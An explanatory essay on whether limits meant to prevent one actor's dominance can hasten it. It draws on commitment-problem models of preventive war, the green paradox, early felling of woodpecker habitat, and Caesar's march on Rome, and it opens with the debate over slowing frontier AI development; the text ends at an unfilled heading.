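# Whether Limits Meant to Prevent One Actor's Dominance Can Bring It About Sooner

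## How a limit on power can speed up its concentration

Lawmakers, rival states and colleagues often try to limit what a powerful actor may do or acquire before it gains the dominance they fear. They pass antitrust laws, sign arms treaties, impose embargoes, set fixed terms of office and occasionally bomb nuclear reactors. These limits are called pre-emptive constraints.

Some limits meant to prevent one actor's dominance have a reputation for hastening it. Caesar marched on Rome after the Senate told him to give up his army; a wave of American mergers followed the antitrust law of 1890; Japan attacked Pearl Harbor within months of losing its American oil. The same worry has now arisen about artificial intelligence. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading companies said they would support slower development. Smaller firms replied that a slowdown would cement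 the leaders' advantage, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

### Backfire and plain failure

A limit can fail without backfiring. Suppose a company holds 40 percent of a market when a new law restricts its takeovers, and ten years later it holds 60 percent. If it would have reached 75 percent without the law, the law helped. If it would have reached 60 percent anyway, the law had no effect. The law backfired only if the company would otherwise have stayed below 60 percent. The rise from 40 to 60 percent is the same in all three cases, so it can't show by itself whether the law backfired.

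A limit backfires when it leaves concentration higher than it would have been without the limit, or brings it about sooner. Concentration here means the share of some capability that the leading actor or a few leaders hold. Let L(t) be that share at time t with the limit and N(t) the share without it. The limit has backfired at time t if L(t) is greater than N(t).

Whether a limit increases concentration can depend on the year in which the effect is measured. A company that expects a merger ban in two years may buy its rivals at once and reach 50 percent of the market in year two instead of year eight. The ban then holds it at 50 percent, when it would otherwise have grown to 80, so the ban looks like a failure in year five but a success by year twenty. The early rise matters more if dominance is hard to undo. A company's market share can erode, but a general who has taken the capital may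 never give it back.

The economist Albert Hirschman (1988) discussed a closely related idea in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, which separates three standard arguments against reform: that it will change nothing (futility), that it will endanger some earlier achievement (jeopardy), and that it will produce the opposite of its aim (perversity). An effect is perverse only if it worsens the very thing the reformers wanted to improve. A law that keeps a company small, as intended, but makes its products more expensive has a drawback, perhaps a serious one, without having backfired.

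Hirschman thought that people allege perverse effects far more often than such effects occur. He argued that a side effect usually cancels only part of a policy's benefit. Seatbelts, for example, may make some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to increase deaths. He expected this pattern because policymakers mostly work in small, repeated steps, which lets them notice and correct a perverse tendency. That reason is weaker for limits on power, because a legislature that provokes a coup cannot amend the law the following year.

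### Concentration of what

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They list political, economic, military, epistemic (control over facts and knowledge) and technological forms of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an extreme case in which one country, one company or even one person ends up with almost all global power.

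One form of concentration can rise while another falls. A government that nationalises a dominant firm and splits its business among ten managers lowers market concentration but gives more economic power to whoever runs the government. Even within one form, the trend can depend on the area measured. Research reviewed by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence* found that American product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. Anyone who claims that a limit backfired therefore has to specify the capability and the territory, and keep to them.

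A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. There are few of them; *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the British Labour government committed to binding rules for a "handful of companies".

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, by repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting those numbers. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and a lawmaker can choose a total as the threshold above which a rule applies.

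An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, with less human work in each round. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model this way, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Recursive self-improvement is relevant to the word "sooner" in the definition of backfire. If it took hold inside one laboratory, Stead and Hobbs note, it could suddenly open or widen a gap in capability, and a lead of a few months might then be worth far more than in an ordinary industry.

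Market concentration in AI varies widely between the use of frontier models and the supply of the hardware behind them. A preprint by Akimitsu measures it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and American antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. By Akimitsu's figures, the use of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly the same as a market of nine equal firms. Advanced packaging, the step that assembles AI chips into working units, scores 8,100. The machines that print the finest circuits score 10,000 because a single company makes them all.

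A low concentration score for use does not mean that capability is widely spread, since a dozen companies can share the customers while one or two have the strongest models. Computing capacity raises a similar problem, and the research organisation Epoch AI treats its ownership and use as separate questions in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. But according to its analysis, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A rule could reduce the number of frontier developers while chip ownership spread, and each side of the argument could then cite data in its favour.

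### Five routes to backfire

*Early action* means speeding up an activity before a limit on it takes effect. Suppose a town announces that from January nobody may cut down an old oak without a permit. In December, owners rush to cut down their oaks, including some who had not planned to.

A *preventive bid* is an attempt to seize dominance now by an actor that expects the limit to weaken it later. For example, a deputy director hears that a spring reorganisation will take away her department, so she challenges her boss for the top job this week, while she still has people to support her. Without the reorganisation, she might have waited for years. Unlike the oak owners, she can lose, and she takes the gamble only because waiting looks worse. Formal models of both routes specify the timing exactly.

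*Substitution* means switching from the restricted activity to another form that the rule does not cover. Hirschman mentions the textbook case of a maximum price for bread. Flour goes into other products, some of the remaining bread sells on the black market, and the average price of a loaf may rise, though he adds that this outcome is not certain. Substitution alone makes a limit useless, but the limit backfires when the new form concentrates power more than the old one did.

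A limit can also speed up concentration through *unequal burden*, when it burdens followers more than leaders relative to their size. Suppose a city orders every food seller to install an expensive air filter. A restaurant chain pays for it out of a week's takings, while a noodle stall has to close and the chain picks up its customers. The leader's share can grow even if its own output falls. If one large firm and its smaller rivals split a market evenly, and a rule cuts the large firm's output by 5 percent and the rivals' by 20 percent, the large firm's share rises to about 54 percent.

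*Enforcer concentration* is the concentration of power in whoever administers the limit. For example, the tenants of a building fear that one family will take over the shared garden, so they lock it and give the caretaker the only key. Then nobody can use the garden without the caretaker's permission. People who watch only the actor they feared can easily overlook this route, because a different actor becomes dominant.

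Some proposals for governing AI list these dangers among their own risks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a plan for an early-warning system for frontier AI, names a disproportionate burden on small and open-source developers, two risks involving the enforcer (capture of the governing unit by established companies and the state's abuse of the coordinator's reporting power), and substitution across borders as development moves to countries with weaker rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and accepts one of these dangers as a consequence of its plan. It proposes a joint project of the United States and its allies that would get the most advanced chips first, and concedes that this could take the world "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Neither admission is evidence that the effect would outweigh what the limit achieves.

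### Four checks on a claim of backfire

Nobody can watch the world in which the limit never existed, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Whether a limit sped up concentration should be judged against the trend before it. On Epoch AI's figures, the five companies' share of compute grew by eight points in seven quarters, a little over one point a quarter. If a law on AI had taken effect at the start of 2026 and the share had risen four points to 75 percent by the end of the year, that would have been about the old pace, though someone would surely have blamed the law.

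Trends can change for other reasons, though, so it also matters what comparable actors did without the limit. If firms in an unregulated country merged just as fast, the regulation was probably not the cause. This check most easily goes wrong in the choice of comparison. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used Monte Carlo methods, which generate many random datasets, to test different rules for selecting cases. Some rules led to valid causal conclusions much more reliably than others. A comparison that a writer picked for its striking contrast deserves little trust.

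The next step is to check whether minutes, letters, orders and diaries show that the limit affected the decision, or only that the decision came later. Public statements need to be read with caution, because people who seize power often claim that their enemies left them no choice. A private note written before the event is stronger evidence than a memoir written after it.

The last check is whether the effect lasted. An actor rushing to beat a deadline often does things it would otherwise have done in the following years, so a later slump cancels out the rush. If the actor's share is back on its old path after three years, the limit mainly changed when the activity happened, unless the actor used those three years to do something irreversible.

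Not every case will allow all four checks. Ancient politics offers few comparable actors, so researchers have to rely more on the records. For a recent regulation, the comparison may be good but the companies' internal papers may be closed. A case that lacks one kind of evidence can still be plausible, but it should count for less than a case that has all four.

### Why the ironic cases mislead

The "cobra effect", the most famous story of a policy backfiring, probably never happened. In the story, which the economist Horst Siebert named in 2001, British officials in India pay for dead cobras, locals breed cobras to collect the money, and the breeders release them when the payments stop. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* checked the story against newspapers and government files. Madras did pay a bounty on snakes from 1872, and the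 monthly count rose from 74 to 425,057 within a year. After spending £15,728, the government halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper mentioned an allegation of breeding in 1873 but doubted it. Officials in Bombay warned in 1877 that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but they cited no breeder. Ten years later, the Bombay Natural History Society told them that the practice was "highly improbable".

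The society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. But it is a snake-rescue group that openly dislikes the story, and its records come largely from Madras, Bombay and Bengal, while the popular version is set in Delhi. Its search therefore does not prove that nobody ever bred cobras for money, but it shows how long a backfire story can circulate without anyone checking the records.

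Hirschman had a similar experience in Colombia. A 1936 land law aimed to turn tenants into owners, but most local accounts held that it had done the reverse, because landowners responded by ejecting their tenants. Hirschman went through the historical record and concluded that the law had produced several useful results and that commentators had "unjustly defamed" it.

True stories can also mislead if people tell them because of how they end. Suppose ten out of a hundred limits backfire, and writers retell eight of those ten, because the irony makes them memorable, but only four of the other ninety. Someone who reads those twelve stories will conclude that two in three limits backfire, when only one in ten does.

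Choosing cases by their outcome also distorts explanations. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome. All three conclusions changed. The same could happen with limits on power. If every backfire in a collection followed a long public debate, the debate would look like the cause until one found that the limits that worked had also followed long debates.

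Successful limits are also hard to find because, when a limit works, often nothing happens. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) examines American sanctions against states that seek nuclear weapons. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, these sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. The states that most fear sanctions don't start programmes, so the sanctions fall on governments that have already decided to bear them. A list of sanctioned states therefore consists mostly of cases in which sanctions failed.

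Cases in which limits backfired can still show in detail how early action or a preventive bid works. Estimating the odds that the next limit will backfire also requires looking at cases in which limits did not backfire.

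## Two models of acting before a limit takes effect

A general who will lose his army in spring has a reason to act in winter, and so does a landowner who will lose the right to fell her pines in spring. Political scientists have modelled cases like the general's, which are preventive bids. Economists have modelled cases like the landowner's, which are early action. The general's opponents can try to dissuade him by offering concessions, but usually nobody pays the landowner to wait.

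### The preventive bid

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war when, because war is costly, there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer. If two states each have an even chance of winning a province, both would do better to split it and keep their soldiers alive. Anyone who explains a war therefore has to show what prevented such a settlement.

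One of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once power has shifted. Suppose one state is growing stronger but its neighbour could still beat it today. The rising state would rather make concessions than fight while it is weak, and it can offer a great deal now. But the neighbour also wants good terms after the shift, and by then nothing will stop the rising state from withdrawing them. The neighbour foresees this and attacks. In the model, both states agree about the odds and understand each other's motives. The neighbour need not expect a later attack, because the peace terms it expects after the shift are enough to make it fight.

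A limit on power can put its target in the position of the declining state. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the same mechanism explains coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. It requires four conditions: the parties cannot bind themselves to a future division of benefits, each can use force or some other power to lock in a share, doing so destroys part of the benefits, and the balance of power shifts over time. All four may well hold for a general facing dismissal, but the first usually fails for a company facing a merger ban, because courts enforce its bargains.

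### A two-period example

Suppose control of a government is worth 1 in each of two periods. An actor can try to seize it by force now, with probability p of success, and a winner keeps it for both periods. A limit takes effect between the periods and lowers the actor's probability of success to p'. An attempt reduces the actor's payoff by c whenever it is made, and p' is at least c, so a late attempt remains a credible threat.

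A bid now is worth 2p − c on average. If the actor waits, the most its rivals can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period they need to offer only what it could get by bidding then, which is p' − c. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p' − c, and the actor bids if

2p − c > 1 + p' − c, or more simply 2p − p' > 1.

With p = 0.7 and c = 0.1, a bid now is worth 1.3. If the limit lowers the later chance, p', to 0.2, peace is worth at most 1.1, so the actor bids (2p − p' is 1.2, above 1). If the limit lowers it only to 0.5, peace can be worth 1.4, so the actor waits (2p − p' is 0.9, below 1). The actor switches from waiting to bidding when the later chance falls below 0.4.

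The cost c drops out of the condition because the rivals make the offers in this example and keep everything that peace saves. A higher cost makes bidding less attractive, but it also lets the rivals offer less in the second period, and the two effects cancel. In Powell's version of the model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings, so cost matters a great deal. When the states are patient, the declining one attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of them, the chance has to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

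Powell's more general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could secure by force.

### How large and how fast a limit can be

The condition in the example can also be written as p − p' > 1 − p. The left side is how much the limit reduces the actor's chance of winning. The right side is the most the rivals can offer the actor today beyond what it could expect from fighting today. If the actor is almost sure to win, the rivals have little more to offer, so even a small limit can provoke a bid. At p = 0.9, any cut of more than 0.1 is enough. At p = 0.5 or below, no limit in this example provokes a bid. A limit is therefore less dangerous if it comes while the feared actor is still weak, which is an argument for acting early.

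A longer limit can also make a bid more likely. If the limit lasts for n periods instead of one, and winning a bid would free the actor from it for all n, the condition becomes n(p − p') > 1 − p. Over three periods, even the mild cut from 0.7 to 0.5 leads to a bid, because the actor loses 0.6 in total and its rivals can still add only 0.3 today. Even an actor with poor odds may bid if it expects the limit to last long enough.

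Phasing a limit in can remove the danger. Suppose there are three periods and a limit lowers the actor's chance from 0.7 to 0.3 after the first. Without the cost, which cancels again, a bid now is worth 2.1 and waiting is worth at most 1.6. If the limit instead lowers the chance to 0.6 after the first period and to 0.3 after the second, waiting is worth up to 2.2 in the first period, against 2.1 for a bid, and up to 1.3 in the second, against 1.2 for a bid. The actor never bids, although it ends up just as weak. The drawback is that its rivals face a strong opponent for one period longer.

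Powell describes another of Fearon's results, about territory that is a source of military strength. If each concession weakens a state only slightly, the state keeps conceding and never fights. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, abruptly changes the odds of winning. Giving up an army when ordered to is a concession of this kind, since it removes the means of resisting the next order.

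*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large, rapid economic shifts in power as exceedingly rare. But a legislature can dismiss a commander in an afternoon, so deliberate limits may set off preventive bids more easily than ordinary decline does, though the model can't show how often this happens.

### Why guarantees often fail

Rivals who want to prevent a bid can promise the actor good treatment after the limit takes effect. In the example with p = 0.7, p' = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the actor needs at least 0.3 in the second period to make waiting worthwhile. By then it could get only 0.1 by threatening to fight. The other 0.2 depends on a promise that its rivals will have no reason to keep. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* says that both states would prefer such a guarantee to war, but know it would be worthless once the rising state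 is dominant.

A guarantee works better if someone else enforces it, or if it leaves the actor some strength of its own. When a European state gained territory, other states expected it to allow them compensating gains, a custom that Fearon interprets as reducing their incentive to attack before it grew stronger. By the same reasoning, a commander such as Caesar might value a few legions above an amnesty that his enemies could revoke. But the legions are part of what the limit was meant to take away. If keeping them raises his later chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4, he no longer gains by bidding now, but he is twice as dangerous afterwards.

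### Early action and the green paradox

The second model deals only with timing and leaves out the contest for power. In *Public policies against global warming*, Sinn (2008) applied it to owners of oil, coal and gas, and argued that climate policies that tighten over time could speed up global warming.

An oil owner can sell a barrel today and invest the money, or leave it underground to sell later. Suppose oil costs nothing to extract, the price is $60 today and $63 next year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The owner does equally well selling in either year, since $60 invested today grows to $63. If the government announces a 10 percent tax starting next year, waiting would bring only $56.70 after tax, so the owner sells today. Sinn called this effect the green paradox and compared the owners to a farmer who harvests in a drizzle because he expects a downpour.

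The paradox depends on the change in the tax more than on its level. If the same 10 percent tax starts today, the owner receives $54 now, which grows to $56.70 in a year, the same amount that waiting would bring. A constant percentage tax therefore doesn't affect when the owner extracts if extraction costs nothing. If extraction is costly, the tax slows it, because the owner pays tax even on the part of the price that only covers costs, and delay postpones those costs.

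In Sinn's model, a rising tax speeds up extraction only if the tax rate grows faster than the owner's discount rate multiplied by the share of extraction costs in the price. He put average production costs for crude oil in 2006 at about 15 percent of the price. With a discount rate of 6 percent, the threshold would be growth of 0.9 percent a year, so a tax of 10 percent would only have to rise above 10.09 percent the next year. He thought the danger was real because the threshold is so low.

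A tax of a fixed sum per barrel has the opposite effect if the sum stays constant. At $6 a barrel, selling today brings $54, or $56.70 after a year's interest, while waiting brings $57. The owner waits, because a fixed payment is worth less in today's money the later it is due. Sinn preferred this design to a percentage tax but doubted that governments could commit to not raising it. This is another commitment problem, because owners who expect a future government to raise the tax may extract now even though current law gives them a reason to wait.

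The result also depends on owners eventually selling the whole stock. Sinn thought it unlikely that a perfect substitute would put a ceiling on the price of fossil fuels, citing the fuel needs of helicopters and fighter planes. If cheap alternatives did leave much of the oil in the ground permanently, a policy could bring some sales forward and still reduce the total. Owners also need time to react. Sinn suggested that a worldwide cap on emissions might succeed if governments introduced it before owners could respond, provided that no large group of countries stayed outside it.

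The green paradox of 2008 is a theoretical result. In *The Green Paradox*, Sinn (2015) repeated the warning as a possibility. The model can't show how much extraction owners have actually brought forward, which is an empirical question. There is better evidence for landowners, because a survey team can count trees.

### Woodpeckers in North Carolina

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids harming a listed species, and the authorities have interpreted harm to include damage to its habitat. An owner whose land has suitable trees but no endangered animals may still cut the trees down. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, usually more than 70 years old, and feeds in pines at least about 30 years old. Under 1985 guidelines, a private owner had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the lost timber income per colony ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

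Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, modelled the owner's choice in two periods. The owner fells early if

(chance that woodpeckers arrive) × (chance that the agency finds them) × (income lost to the restrictions) > (cost of felling early).

If the two chances are 0.3 and 0.8 and the restrictions would cost $80,000, the expected loss is $19,200. The owner cuts the trees before their best age if doing so costs her less than that. Unlike the general, she has no minimum size of threat, so even a small risk is enough if her trees are nearly ready for the sawmill.

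To test the model, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots, conducted in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Between the surveys, owners felled trees on 385 of the plots. As a measure of the risk that woodpeckers would move onto a plot, they counted the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of it. They compared plots with many and few colonies nearby, controlling for the value, age and species of the trees, site quality and type of owner.

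Owners near many woodpeckers were more likely to fell their trees. The estimated chance of felling a 50-year-old stand was 44.1 percent with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 percent with 171. Owners in areas with many birds also felled trees about three years younger than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael thought it more plausible that a few owners had changed their plans drastically than that everyone had cut slightly earlier. One landowner, Ben Cone, shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40. The estimate for colonies within 5 miles also showed more felling near the birds, but it was too imprecise to exclude chance. The result may have been weak because some of these owners were already under restrictions and could not fell.

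The study compares different places under the same rule, so some unmeasured difference between the places could explain part of the gap. An independent study with another design makes it less likely that such differences explain all of it. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that publishing a habitat map brought land development forward by roughly a year, and that parcels on the map lost value. It is less certain which owners respond. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998) found a response among forestry companies but not among other private owners. The 2003 study tested something different, whether the type of owner affected the overall chance of felling, and found no clear difference.

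A follow-up by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early felling in data from the 1990s. In the meantime, the wildlife agency had drafted rules that roughly halved the land an owner had to protect, and in 1995 it had started the Safe Harbor programme. According to News From The States, an owner in the programme agrees to maintain the number of woodpeckers already on the land. If more arrive, the owner may remove their trees after giving 60 days' written notice. Both changes reduce the expected loss, so the model predicts less early felling. The most worried owners may also have already cut their trees in the 1980s. The follow-up also found that the Act reduced felling in national forests in the Pacific Northwest, so whether it hastened or slowed felling depended on who managed the land.

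Even in the 1980s, early felling did not necessarily mean that the Act backfired. Lueck and Michael estimated that owners had felled between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres in the southern Coastal Plain, out of 961,000 acres of pine old enough for the birds. Under ideal conditions, the felled land might have supported 25 to 76 colonies. The net effect also depends on how many colonies survived because the Act protected their trees, which the study does not estimate. *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2007), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites four studies as powerful evidence that the Act "may be endangering endangered species", but the acreage figures alone do not support so strong a conclusion.

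### What a historian can check

Both models predict action before the limit takes effect, but they differ in how people respond to a mild limit. Early action should increase with the expected loss, so a mild limit causes a small rush. A preventive bid happens only above a threshold, so the actor may tolerate several mild limits in a row and then risk everything to resist one that is only slightly harsher.

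If a preventive bid took place, letters and minutes from before it should show the actor comparing its chances now with its chances later, and turning down good terms because it doubted they would last. The commitment problem is a poor explanation if the actor's prospects were stable or if it refused a guarantee that someone could have enforced. Powell notes that a state may also attack because deterring an enemy forever costs too much. President Eisenhower raised that possibility in 1953, when he wrote that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive America to war or to dictatorship.

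Fearon applies the model cautiously to 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia had no way to commit itself to restraint in the Balkans. But the Germans also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself. So even if a leader's diary confirms that he feared decline, it may not show how much that fear contributed to the war.

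Early action should appear in dated records such as permits, sales and mergers as a rush after the announcement and a slump after the rule begins. The rush should be largest among those who stand to lose most and can act most easily. *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an opinion piece in Reason, reports that residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, felled mature pines that year as soon as they learned that officials were mapping woodpecker habitat. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report of a larger rush in 1999. After the same state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months.

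Both models assume that the actor can bring its activity forward. A landowner with ten-year-old pines has little worth felling, and an oil company whose wells already run at full capacity can't sell next decade's oil this year. Similarly, an AI developer can't act before a waiting period takes effect if its model is still in training and all its chips are busy. But with more notice it could buy more chips, so longer notice can cause a rush that shorter notice would not.

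Uncertain enforcement weakens both motives for acting early. Suppose the actor in the two-period example thinks the limit may never be enforced. Its chance of success would fall to 0.2 with enforcement but stay at 0.7 without it. The actor bids now only if it thinks enforcement is more than 60 percent likely. The landowner's expected loss shrinks in the same way, but she may still cut down her trees if doing so costs her little.

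If a limit is imposed without notice, nobody can act before it is announced. But it may take months to have its full effect, and until then the target can still make a preventive bid. For example, a country under a fuel embargo has declining military chances as it uses up its stored fuel, and it can attack before the fuel runs out, as Japan's decision for war in 1941 illustrates.

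## Caesar in 49 BC and Louis-Napoleon in 1851

Julius Caesar marched on Rome in January 49 BC, days after the Senate moved to strip him of his army. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, the president of France, overthrew the constitution in December 1851, about five months before his four-year term ran out. Each man had soldiers and expected to be much weaker once the limit took effect, so both seem to have seized power to prevent that. But both had wanted power long before, so the limits may have changed only when and how they took it.

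### Caesar's command in Gaul

The Roman Republic elected two consuls every year as its highest officials. Caesar was consul in 59 BC, then governed Gaul and spent most of a decade conquering what is now France. While he held the command, he had an army and nobody could put him on trial. He wanted a second consulship when he came home, but a candidate normally had to canvass in Rome in person, and a general lost his command on entering the city. In 52 BC the ten tribunes, officials who could veto public business, carried a law that let Caesar stand for election without being in Rome. According to Morstein-Marx (2007), in *Caesar's Alleged Fear of Prosecution and His "Ratio Absentis"*, the original reason was that a trip to Rome for the election might have interrupted the war.

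Caesar also had a personal reason to value the exemption. In 60 BC he had returned from Spain hoping for a triumph, the victory parade that was a Roman general's greatest honour. He had to stay outside the city until he celebrated it, so he asked to run for consul without entering Rome. Cato, his most persistent opponent, blocked the request, and Caesar gave up the triumph to run. Ten years later he wanted both a triumph and a consulship, and he had reason to expect delays. Four of the last five generals to celebrate triumphs before the civil war had waited outside Rome for two to five years.

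Attempts to recall Caesar began in 51 BC, when the consul Marcus Marcellus argued that the war in Gaul was over and the reason for the exemption no longer applied. Pompey, Rome's other great general and once Caesar's son-in-law, opposed replacing Caesar early. But from April 50 BC Pompey gave the impression that he would accept Caesar as consul only if Caesar first handed over his provinces and army. Caesar refused, and he also passed up the election of 50 BC, his last good chance to run while still commanding in Gaul. Morstein-Marx suspects that Caesar expected officials to reject his candidacy or arrange his defeat. Caesar's opponents now feared that he would keep his army for another year, and perhaps until the Senate gave in.

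### Curio's proposal and the Rubicon

The tribune Curio threatened to veto any replacement for Caesar unless Pompey gave up his command as well. According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, a Greek history written about two centuries later, Caesar had secretly bought the support of Curio, who was deep in debt. Curio's argument was serious even if Caesar had paid him to make it. In Plutarch's *Life of Pompey*, he warns that weakening one of the two generals doubles the power of the other.

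The Senate voted in December. By Appian's account, the consul Gaius Marcellus held separate votes on the two commands, and the senators chose to replace Caesar but to leave Pompey in place. Then Curio asked whether both should disarm, and 370 senators voted for this and 22 against. Marcellus dismissed them with the words "Enjoy your victory and have Caesar for a master." After a false rumour that Caesar was already marching, he went to Pompey, gave him a sword and told him to take command of the army at Capua, which included two legions of roughly 5,000 men each that had recently come from Caesar's army. Marcellus did this without a vote of the Senate.

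Caesar lowered his demands as war approached. He offered to keep only two legions and the provinces nearest Italy until he became consul, and finally to keep only one legion. Appian reports that the two-legion offer satisfied Pompey but that the consuls refused it. On 1 January 49 BC the Senate received a letter in which Caesar promised to resign if Pompey did, and threatened to come quickly and take revenge if Pompey did not.

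On 7 January the Senate passed an emergency decree calling on the magistrates to protect the state. Appian adds that the Senate declared Caesar's army a public enemy. Two tribunes who had sided with Caesar fled to him disguised as slaves. About three days later he led a single legion across the Rubicon, the small river that separated his province from Italy. The following year he defeated Pompey and held his second consulship, and by early 44 BC he was dictator for life.

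### Did Caesar fear a trial?

A common explanation is that Caesar went to war to avoid prosecution. The main evidence comes from the biographer Suetonius, who writes that Cato had often threatened to prosecute Caesar as soon as he gave up his army, and that people were saying he would have to defend himself in a court ringed by armed men. Suetonius also cites the historian Asinius Pollio, who was at Pharsalus, where Caesar beat Pompey. According to Pollio, Caesar looked at the dead and said that his enemies had wanted this, and that they would have convicted him despite his victories if he had not turned to his army. Appian also writes that Caesar feared becoming a private citizen exposed to his enemies.

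Morstein-Marx finds this evidence thin. Suetonius wrote a century and a half after the events, and Caesar's remark at Pharsalus was an excuse for the Roman dead on the field. Prosecutors would have had to attack what Caesar did as consul in 59 BC, and a conviction would have cast doubt on laws that had benefited many powerful people, including Pompey. The recent trial of the politician Milo, at which Pompey had posted soldiers, was not much of a model for trying Caesar either. Those soldiers protected the jurors from a crowd that wanted a conviction, whereas a crowd at Caesar's trial would have demanded an acquittal.

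If a trial was planned, it is harder to explain why the people who should have known about it didn't mention it. On 27 December 50 BC the statesman Cicero wrote a letter that went through the moves open to each side. The only way he considered of stopping Caesar from becoming consul was to refuse his candidacy. He didn't mention a trial there or in his other letters of those weeks. Caesar didn't mention one in his own account of the war either, although a plot to convict a victorious general would have helped his case.

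Morstein-Marx adds an argument from the peace talks of late January 49 BC, when Caesar offered to give up his exemption and canvass in Rome in person. A man who had started a war to avoid a trial would hardly have made that offer sincerely. Even if it was a bluff, Cicero took it seriously and thought the terms gave Caesar his consulship and his triumph. But the offer is weaker evidence of what Caesar feared in December, because by late January he had invaded Italy, and a jury might have been less willing to convict him after seeing what his army could do.

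One contemporary letter poses a problem for Morstein-Marx's argument. In August 50 BC Cicero's friend Caelius wrote that Caesar was convinced he could not be safe if he left his army. Morstein-Marx takes "safe" to refer to Caesar's honours and career, and sees no need to assume that he feared a trial. That is possible, but the word could also mean that Caesar feared for his freedom. Prosecution was probably not the main reason for the war, but it may have been one of several dangers Caesar saw in coming home without his army.

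Caesar could have had reason for a preventive bid even without a threatened trial, because he also stood to lose his consulship and his triumph. Pompey's terms would have given Caesar the consulship, but only after he had disarmed, and a hostile consul might then have presided over the election. Caesar turned down these good terms, as the model predicts, which surprised Cicero. But no surviving text gives Caesar's reasons or shows that he doubted the terms would last, so Morstein-Marx has to infer his reasons from the way his opponents had behaved.

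### Pompey as the alternative

Pompey had exceptional powers before the crisis. In 52 BC, after months of riots, he became sole consul, although the office was designed for two people. Appian describes Pompey's soldiers charging a crowd that had interrupted a trial and killing several people. The Senate then voted him two more legions and extended his command over his provinces. Appian writes that Pompey was still the real ruler of Rome when his consulship ended.

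Most of these powers were a response to disorder, though people sometimes describe them as a check on Caesar. In the same year, Pompey did not oppose the law that let Caesar stand for election in his absence. Only Pompey's commission of December 50 BC, which came with a levy of troops across Italy, was clearly directed at Caesar.

While Caesar and Pompey both had armies, neither dominated the state. If Caesar alone had disarmed, Pompey would have had no military rival, which is the danger of enforcer concentration. Some senators accepted that risk because they thought Pompey the better republican, and he had in fact disbanded a victorious army in 62 BC. Pompey was much less willing to disarm together with Caesar because, according to Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, he knew he would be far weaker than Caesar if both put themselves in the people's hands.

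Morstein-Marx's later book, *Julius Caesar and the Roman People* (2021), treats the crisis as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither armed. If Dio is right, this fits Pompey poorly, because he did not want both sides to disarm. Cicero had a long talk with Pompey in late December and came away thinking that Pompey did not even want peace.

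Caesar ended up with far more power than Pompey had ever held. Whether the attempt to check him backfired depends on what he would have done with an ordinary second consulship. His offers suggest he might have settled for one. Pompey told Cicero that Caesar would throw the constitution into chaos as consul even without an army, and a popular consul with thousands of loyal veterans could certainly have tried. The recall probably brought one-man rule sooner, but nobody can say whether Rome would otherwise have escaped it.

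### Louis-Napoleon's single term

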